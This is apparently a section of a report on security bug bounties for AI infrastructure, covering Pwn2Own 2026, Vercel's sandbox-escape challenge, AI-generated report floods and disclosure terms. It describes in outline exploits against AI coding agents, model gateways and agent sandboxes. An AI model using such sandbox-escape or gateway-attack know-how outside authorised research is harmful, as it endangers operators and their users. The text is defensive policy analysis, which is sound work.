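### Results at Pwn2Own

At Pwn2Own, researchers attack current software on stage, within a time limit. The Zero Day Initiative, part of Trend Micro, runs the contest and passes the details to the vendors, who have 90 days to release a fix before it publishes them. The Berlin event in May 2026 paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, according to Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. On the first day, AI and NVIDIA targets accounted for $268,000 of the $523,000 paid. These were the successful entries, from Childs's results for that day:

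| Target | What it does | Successful entries | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Connects containers to accelerators | One, using a single bug | $50,000 |
| LiteLLM | Forwards requests to models | One chain of three bugs; one entry with known bugs | $40,000 and $8,000 |
| LM Studio | Runs models on the user's own computer | One chain of five bugs | $40,000 |
| Chroma | Stores data for AI systems to search | One chain of two bugs | $20,000 |
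| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Converts models for NVIDIA's training software | Three, each using a single bug | $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000 |
| OpenAI Codex | Writes and runs code | One new bug; one known bug | $40,000 and $10,000 |
| Anthropic Claude Code | Writes and runs code | One known bug | $20,000 |

The LiteLLM and LM Studio chains both included server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker cannot reach directly. This is a serious danger for a gateway, which often holds the passwords for several AI services and sits on a company's internal network. The results for coding agents are less relevant to serving infrastructure, because these agents mostly run on a programmer's own machine.

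Contests can pay part of a prize for a flaw that is already known. On the third day, two more teams broke into Claude Code with known flaws, and each received $20,000. In 2025, a team earned $15,000 for exploiting Triton with a bug that NVIDIA knew about but had not patched (Zero Day Initiative, 2025). Partial payment makes a long search less risky than under Apple's rules, which reward only the first report. It also lets the public see when a vendor has left a known flaw unpatched, which an ordinary bounty would usually keep private.

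Total prize money grew from 2025 to 2026, but the average payment per flaw fell from about $37,200 to about $27,600. securitypointbreak (2026) gives the 2025 total as $1,078,750 for 29 flaws. The fall may be partly because later winners against the same target often earn less, as happened with Megatron Bridge.

Contestants also choose their targets. Trend Micro counted 13 possible AI targets in 2026, and contestants tried ten of them. A target that nobody attacks may be very secure, or the prize may be too small for the work involved. A successful attack on stage doesn't show that a particular operator is vulnerable, since the operator may have changed the settings or added another layer of defence.

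Total prize pools are a poor guide to what researchers will earn, because a sponsor that expects few people to succeed can advertise a very large pool at little cost. *Bug Hunters Could Earn Up To $5M With Apple's New Security Bounty* (Harris, 2025) reports that the cloud security company Wiz announced a contest for December 2025 with $4.5 million in rewards. Wiz was offering that amount, whereas Pwn2Own actually paid out its $1.3 million.

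### Vercel's $1 million challenge

Vercel sells sandboxes in which AI agents can run unchecked code. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine that shares a server with other customers' sandboxes. Vercel (2026) invited researchers to break out of these sandboxes from 18 August to 1 September 2026, offering up to $50,000 per report from a $1 million pool.

Researchers could attack either the virtual machine or the firewall that limits which internet addresses a sandbox may contact. Escaping from the container inside the virtual machine did not count, because Vercel does not rely on the container for security. Researchers had to demonstrate a flaw's effect on the live service, and Vercel would not pay for flaws found only by reading code.

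Vercel's final tally listed one critical finding, PwnEscape. Yibelo's team found the underlying flaw within three days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the source code and suggested attack paths, while people set the direction and checked the results on real machines. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) repeated a report that the payment was $50,000.

The team demonstrated only the host memory leak on Vercel's live sandboxes. They crashed and took over a host on their own machines, which they had set up to match Vercel's. This was sensible because a crash on the live service would have stopped every sandbox on that server, while the leak confirmed that Vercel's real configuration was vulnerable. The leak still carried some risk, because a researcher cannot know in advance whose data will come out. Vercel found no evidence in any submission that someone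 had read customers' data, according to The Hacker News.

Vercel's setup runs on Linux and Firecracker, which are both open source, so the team was able to copy it and in effect build its own research environment. PCC researchers could not do the same without Apple's help.

$50,000 was a good price for Vercel. Three months earlier, a team at Pwn2Own had earned $200,000 for attacking VMware ESXi, a commercial product for running virtual machines, with an exploit that could run code across the boundary between customers. But Yibelo's company also got a great deal of publicity, which may be worth more to a security firm than the $150,000 difference.

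### The case for an ordinary bounty

In an ordinary bounty, researchers test the live service, with its real settings, traffic and mistakes. Dittmar and colleagues needed Apple's live servers to discover that PCC accepted blank token signatures. Live testing also covers gateways, load balancers and account systems, which Apple's published images leave out.

This kind of programme is also cheaper to set up. The operator needs rules, a way to receive reports and people to assess them, but it does not have to adapt its software for a virtual machine or keep a public copy up to date. Most of the remaining cost is rewards, which the operator owes only when someone finds a flaw. Rewards can add up for a company with many products. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*.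 But it did not have to hire those researchers to get their findings.

These are good reasons for every operator to begin with an ordinary bounty. Its main weakness is that it leaves some promises mostly untested, such as a promise that even the operator's own staff cannot read users' prompts. Testing that promise fully would require researchers to act as dishonest administrators, which no sensible operator would let strangers do on a live service. A researcher in Google's Root-in-Cloud tier starts with no access to the victim's project, and one in Vercel's challenge starts as a customer. Selmanaj could act as a dishonest administrator in his attack on PCC because he was working on his own virtual machine.

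The rules of live programmes also limit what researchers can test. Google tells cloud researchers to "only ever target your own accounts", as SecurityWeek reported, and its general rules do not authorise tests of its cloud customers' applications. Both restrictions are necessary, but they make it hard to find flaws that appear only when two customers' data are on the same machine, unless the researcher pays for several accounts that happen to be placed together.

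Operators that use mostly open-source parts could improve on this with little effort by publishing the versions and security settings they run, so that researchers can build a close copy, as Yibelo's team did. They could then reserve the live bounty for confirming what researchers find in the copy. An attacker would also learn something from the list, but a determined one can often work out much of it by probing. Operators with private software or unusual hardware would have to do more of what Apple does.

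The table compares what each design gives researchers and what it is likely to miss. The last column is a judgement based on each programme's rules.

| Programme | What the researcher receives | What they may attack | Proof required | Top reward | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme | An ordinary account | Live AI products | Harm to a victim's account or data, or another listed effect | $30,000 | Data that the operator keeps or its staff can read |
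| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | An ordinary account | Live AI products and agents | For hijacked agents, success at least half the time | Not stated at launch | Rare failures that affect many users |
| OpenAI's security bounty | An ordinary account | OpenAI's live systems | Evidence of a security flaw | Nearly $172,000 | Attacks by insiders |
| Google Cloud's Root-in-Cloud | A designated account to break into | The live cloud, but not customers' projects | Cryptographic proof of access | $250,000 | Attacks by insiders, and later stages of attacks on Borg |
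| Private AI Compute and Private Processing | Less than the hired auditors get | For auditors, whatever the contract covers | An auditor's written finding | No separate reward found | Changes after the audit and parts outside the contract |
| Open-source components | Source code and a program to run | The researcher's own copy | Depends on who is paying | $250,000 for Linux in kvmCTF, but often nothing | Each operator's settings and private code |
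| AI targets at Pwn2Own 2026 | A list of targets and prizes | The listed software, on stage | A working exploit within the time limit | $50,000 paid for the Container Toolkit | Programs that nobody chooses, and operators' own settings |
| Vercel's challenge | An ordinary sandbox | The live sandbox and its firewall | A live demonstration | $50,000 | Flaws that take longer than two weeks to find |
| Apple's PCC bounty | Server images, some source code and a virtual machine | The researcher's own copy of a node | A working exploit and a detailed analysis | $1,000,000 | Production settings, heavy traffic and real hardware |

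## Handling reports: entry rules, legal protection and machine-written submissions

Every bounty depends on triagers who can tell real flaws from mistaken reports. Their time has become scarcer because a language model can write a convincing security report in minutes, and a triager may need hours to disprove it. Submissions to Bugcrowd, the platform that takes OpenAI's vulnerability reports, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026. Most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

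### How a backlog builds up

Suppose an operator has 60 staff hours a week for triage and each report takes 90 minutes to check, so the team can handle 40 reports a week. Suppose also that reports multiply at about the rate Bugcrowd saw, and that AI tools find two more valid flaws a week.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 30 | 130 |
| Valid reports per week | 6 (20%) | 8 (6%) |
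| Hours needed to check everything | 45 | 195 |
| Hours of checking per valid report | 7.5 | 24.4 |
| Valid flaws confirmed per week | 6 | About 2.5 |
| Backlog after ten weeks | None | 900 reports |

The team receives more valid reports than before but confirms fewer than half as many as it used to, because it spends most of its time on invalid ones. Someone who submits a valid report in week ten will wait more than five months for anyone to read it, and an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime. To keep up without hiring, the team would have to cut each check to 28 minutes, which is long enough to dismiss nonsense but perhaps not to understand a subtle fault in a server's startup code.

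### Caps, deposits and suspended payments

Operators responded to the flood in different ways during 2026:

| Date | Operator | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | curl | Ended rewards | Rewards encouraged people to invent problems |
| April | Nextcloud | Paused its bounty | A massive increase in low-quality reports |
| May | GitHub | Required a working demonstration and enforced its scope more strictly | New tools, including AI, made it easier to take part |
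| June | Apple | Capped each researcher's open reports | Growing volume of AI-generated submissions |
| September (when reported) | Intel | Suspended payments | None |
| 1 October | Google | Stopped taking product reports in its open-source programme until 2027 | Invalid AI submissions |

The programmers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said its bounty had led to "overload and abuse", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. They ended the bounty and moved their reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. They later called that move a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (curl, 2026). They objected to unchecked reports, not to AI itself. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a Swedish news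 site that Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

GitHub has split its bounty into public and private parts and uses researchers' track records to decide their initial access. Google paused its open-source bug bounty program after thousands of sloppy reports reportedly overwhelmed engineers and open-source maintainers (Uko, 2026, *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*).

It is less clear why Intel suspended its bounty. The program had paid up to $100,000 per flaw, and its replacement pays nothing, as Downing (2026) reported in *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*. Westphal (2026), in *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren*, suggests that AI tools may have produced too many reports, but calls this speculation. It is also unclear whether the suspension is permanent. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel leállította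 a pénzes bug bounty programját* (2026) reports that AMD's bounty was also on hold at the time, though AMD does not appear to have confirmed this. Intel's suspension removes a possible source of payment for researchers who find flaws in the processors in PCC's Google servers.

Many bounty platforms have changed their entry rules too, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes several of the new rules. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. Bugcrowd permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. On HackerOne, the Node.js project blocked new researchers with no track record from submitting reports.

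### How Apple's cap blocked a real flaw

Apple limits how many reports a researcher may have open but doesn't disclose the number. Researchers who reach the limit reportedly have to wait 30 days, but can ask for more capacity (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*).

Bynario, a seven-person security startup in Milan, reached the limit after ChatGPT helped it identify more than 50 potential macOS flaws in three weeks. One was in Screen Sharing, which lets people control a Mac remotely. If the Mac's owner had turned on an old form of password login, an attacker could read protected data or create files with root privileges. The limit initially prevented Bynario from reporting this flaw. Apple later contacted the company, investigated and fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-43760). Apple's advisory credits Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, and two other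 researchers.

A cap encourages researchers to send their best findings first, and Bynario might have avoided the problem by holding back weaker ones. But researchers cannot plan well around a limit they don't know. A cap also counts all reports equally, so it restricts a productive team but does little about a thousand people who each send one bad report. Ticong suggests a faster route for reports that Apple can reproduce and for researchers with a good history.

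Apple has a harsher penalty for repeated bad reports. Its guidelines let it stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days if they keep submitting theoretical issues or AI findings that nobody has properly validated. The researcher earns no rewards or credit during that time, and more than two pauses may lead to permanent removal. Apple makes an exception for reports that include a captured Target Flag, its built-in proof of an attacker's access, or "a fully packaged virtualization of iOS or macOS".

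This exception seems to leave out PCC, which has no Target Flags and whose software is neither iOS nor macOS. Yet PCC is the Apple product for which researchers can most easily package a virtual machine. Apple could fix this by adding PCC to the exception.

### A model of anti-spam rules

Entry rules save triage time, but they may also drive away people who would have found serious flaws. Oyama and colleagues modeled this trade-off mathematically, treating proof requirements, deposits and submission limits as a single burden, which they call friction. Only researchers face it, because attackers never submit reports.

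In the model, researchers and attackers race to find severe flaws, and whoever puts in more effort is more likely to get there first. Researchers join until the expected payoff from searching equals the friction:

expected payoff with n researchers = friction

Each extra researcher reduces the payoff for the others, so more friction means fewer researchers. The operator's expected cost is

C = K × (A × D + W × b) + β × E

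K is the probability that a severe flaw is present at release. A is the attackers' share of first discoveries, and D is the damage from each. W is the researchers' share, and b is the bounty. E is the researchers' total effort, and β is the triage work that each unit of effort creates. More friction reduces E and W, which saves money on triage and bounties, but it also increases A and therefore the expected damage from attacks.

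In the main example, an increase in friction shrinks the pool from about 26 researchers to 9. The result depends on β, with costs in the model's own units:

| Triage burden (β) | Cost with low friction | Cost with high friction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The two costs are equal at a β of about 0.211. Below that point the operator spends less on triage and bounties but loses more to attacks. The break-even point rises with D, the cost of an exploited flaw, from 0.118 at 10 units to 0.849 at 100. Friction is therefore most likely to hurt the operators that would lose the most from an exploited flaw.

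These results assume that the operator leaves its bounty unchanged. If it keeps adjusting the bounty to the best level, friction never helps in the main example, because the operator could discourage researchers more cheaply by paying less. Platforms may not notice the harm, because the remaining researchers have fewer rivals and win more often, so average earnings per active researcher can rise while the total number of flaws they find falls.

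Oyama and colleagues also derive a test that an operator can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if

savings > damage per exploited flaw × drop in valid severe reports

Suppose a new rule saves $300,000 a year and valid severe reports fall by two. The rule has certainly paid off if an exploited flaw would cost less than $150,000. If it would cost more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not find every unreported flaw.

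The model's biggest omission is junk reports. It assumes that every report comes from a genuine expert and costs the same to process, so it leaves out the main benefit of anti-spam rules. It also assumes that attackers win most races. When the researchers reduced the share of races that attackers win to between 5% and 50%, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, so friction would help in more cases.

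PCC differs from the model in several other ways. Entry rules add little friction for someone who spends months on one attack, because a cap on open reports is unlikely to affect them and they have to build a working exploit anyway. But a rule like Node.js's could exclude an expert in processors or cryptography who has never submitted a bounty report. So few people are able to study PCC that losing even one could matter more than it would in the model, which uses smooth curves.

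Attackers and researchers may also look for different flaws. Measured overlap between independent discoverers ranges from under 1% over 90 days to about 40% over 14 years. An intruder inside a data centre can exploit weaknesses that a researcher with a virtual machine never sees. If attackers and researchers rarely find the same flaws, losing a few researchers helps attackers less, though the flaws those researchers would have found stay unrepaired for longer.

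### What AI can find

Bug bounty programs can't reject all AI-generated reports outright, because some describe flaws that people have missed. In December 2026, Anthropic published tests of AI on logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Many of these bugs cause no crash, so traditional automated tools tend to miss them. The archive flaw that Selmanaj found in PCC caused no crash either.

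In the experiment that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite, and gave a model the code from before each fix. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. A bug counted as found if any of those inputs gave different results in the fixed and unfixed versions.

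The researchers tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5. In some runs they gave the model only the code, and in others they also gave it the rule the code was supposed to follow.

| Method | Found from code alone | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model tries to prove the code correct in informal steps | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
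| The model helps a fuzzer, which feeds the program many inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| The model directs symbolic execution, a mathematical search of a program's possible paths | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed, from 13 the model had spotted |

Newer models found many more bugs when reviewing code without being told the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

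The researchers also found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra and the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. The Caliptra finding is the most relevant to AI servers because Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, the kind of component on which attestation depends. A logic flaw there could undermine a security guarantee without any visible failure.

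The experiment supports giving AI findings serious attention, but it provides little evidence of how many would waste a triager's time. With 1,000 attempts per run, a model could be wrong 999 times and still succeed. The automatic check also relied on a version with the flaw repaired, which doesn't exist for a new flaw.

It therefore makes sense for the finder to check machine-written reports before submitting them. Anthropic's researchers used an AI agent to find hundreds of possible bugs in Python software, and they carefully reviewed each one before sending it to the maintainers. This checking can delay reports of real bugs. Crosley quotes the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying he had many Linux kernel bugs that he could not report because he had not yet validated them.

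The model did much better when it knew the rule, which suggests another use for published security requirements. If an operator states exactly what its software must never do, people and AI tools can test for it. For example, a model can check code against the rule "no log field may contain text from a prompt", while "protect user privacy" is too vague to test.

### Would a reproducibility requirement help?

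An operator with a research environment could require every report to include a script that demonstrates the attack there. The operator's staff would run the script on a clean copy of the release named in the report and check the result.

In the earlier triage example, suppose this screening takes ten minutes of staff time per report and passes all eight valid reports and 12 of the 122 invalid ones. Screening then takes about 22 hours a week, and fully checking the 20 remaining reports takes 30. The team can now handle all 130 reports in about 52 of its 60 hours.

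Requiring a working demonstration would remove most reports in which a model has imagined a function or misunderstood the code. It would be less effective against attacks that work only under unrealistic conditions. For example, a script could turn on a dangerous setting that no production server uses, then demonstrate a reproducible leak. Selmanaj's valid attack also depended on supplying a false configuration, so someone still has to judge whether a real attacker could do the same. As AI agents improve, they will also write more scripts that pass the test, though a working demonstration is still much more useful than an unsupported claim.

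A strict requirement would shut out valuable reports. PCC's research environment needs a suitable Mac, which excludes some students and people in poorer countries. It also cannot reproduce a fault in Apple's gateway, an attack on a physical server or a mistake in production settings, such as the one that apparently let blank token signatures through.

Some problems can be reported without an exploit as proof. For example, someone who receives part of an answer meant for another user should report it immediately, without trying to reproduce it. Oyama and colleagues cite a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but triagers wanted proof that would have required using the keys in an attack, and closed the reports without payment.

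Reproduction would therefore work better as a way to get priority than as an entry requirement. Operators could exempt reproduced reports from caps and check them first, while keeping a short form for urgent leaks and findings that only apply to live systems. Form length also matters. Forms ranged from seven to 53 fields across the systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed. Researchers wanted a simple way to report, while recipients wanted more detail.

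### Legal protection and the right to publish

A safe harbour protects researchers only from legal action by the company that offers it. AMD promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules, and not to start a criminal investigation against them. A researcher who comes across someone else's personal data must stop testing, keep no copy and alert AMD. The promise does not cover other companies' systems, an important limit for AI services because one server may contain software and hardware from several companies. A promise from Apple would not stop Google from objecting to a test of Google's host software, and neither company can prevent a public prosecutor from bringing charges.

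Tests on the researcher's own machine avoid much of this risk, because laws against hacking generally concern access to computers without the owner's permission. Any remaining legal risk comes mainly from the software licence and from copyright law, which varies by country and can restrict copying and reverse engineering. Apple's lawsuit against Corellium over virtual iPhones shows that a researcher can face legal trouble without breaking into anyone's servers. A safe harbour for a research environment should therefore cover reverse engineering, modified copies of the software and honest mistakes about the licence, as well as hacking.

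The operator also loses some control. It can suspend the account of a researcher who is probing a live service, but it cannot see what researchers do on their own Macs or stop them from publishing the results. It has to rely on the terms they accepted, so the details of those terms matter more.

Apple withholds rewards from anyone who publishes a flaw before it releases a fix, and its guidelines set no date after which a researcher may publish and still be paid. AMD requires written consent to publish, as Intel did under its former bounty. These terms let an operator delay publication indefinitely, and the researcher may have to choose between warning the public and getting paid.

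A fixed deadline gives the operator a reason to act. Cloud services should usually need less time than products that customers update themselves. An extension makes sense if the same flaw affects phones or another company's chips, but the operator should have to explain the delay and give a new date. Anonymous reporting could protect researchers who don't trust an operator's promises, but only three of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey allowed it.

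### AMD's disputed $10,000

A dispute at AMD shows how much these terms can matter, though it concerned desktop software. A researcher known as MrBruh examined AMD's automatic updater on a new gaming PC. The program downloaded updates over an unencrypted connection and ran them without checking who had made them. An attacker on the same network could therefore replace an update with a malicious program.

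MrBruh, in *The RCE that AMD wouldn’t fix*, gives this sequence for 2026:

- On 6 February, MrBruh reported the flaw. The same day, AMD's bounty platform closed the report as out of scope because the attacker had to intercept network traffic. MrBruh published an account.
- The next day, AMD said it would look into the flaw after all. It asked MrBruh to take the post down because it appeared to break the programme's rules, and MrBruh agreed.
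- AMD decided to fix the flaw, assign a CVE number and credit MrBruh, but not to pay. It then asked for a longer embargo because other tools were affected.
- The embargo ended on 9 June, after 124 days by MrBruh's count.

MrBruh estimated that the flaw would have earned about $10,000 if AMD had considered it in scope. This may be too high, because AMD scored the flaw's severity at 7.7, and its reward table lists $5,000 for software flaws scored between 7.0 and 8.9. The maximum for software is $10,000.

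The delay was also partly reasonable. AMD (2026) released the fix for one affected tool on 13 March and the last fix on 29 May. MrBruh replied that the repair could have been as simple as changing a few addresses to use encryption, and found that the updated program still lacked the signature check AMD had described.

AMD also changed its rules. Its earlier terms already barred researchers from disclosing vulnerabilities without written consent, but did not mention reports that AMD had rejected. The later version extends the ban to a report that is "ineligible for bounty or is out of scope". TechSpot says AMD seems to have accused MrBruh of breaking a rule that the company introduced only afterwards. That is slightly overstated, since AMD could argue that the old wording already covered the post. Still, researchers could reasonably have assumed that they were free to publish a closed report.

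TechRadar's *AMD denies researcher $10,000 bug bounty reward* reports that AMD changed the rule after the press coverage in June. But a copy of the rules with activity up to 11 April, apparently from 2026, already contains the new wording, so AMD probably made the change while MrBruh was waiting. AMD had already rejected MrBruh's report under its existing scope, so the change did not affect the award.

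Reporting the next flaw to AMD is now less attractive, because AMD may refuse to pay for it and still forbid the researcher to discuss it. AMD also allows for later changes to its terms, which adds to the risk. Intel did the same in its former bounty, reserving the right to change the terms "at its sole discretion".

Operators can reduce this uncertainty by publishing dated versions of their rules and judging each report under the version in force when it arrived. If they reject a report and do not plan a fix, they should let the researcher publish. If they later decide to fix the flaw, they can ask for an embargo with an end date and offer some payment for the wait.
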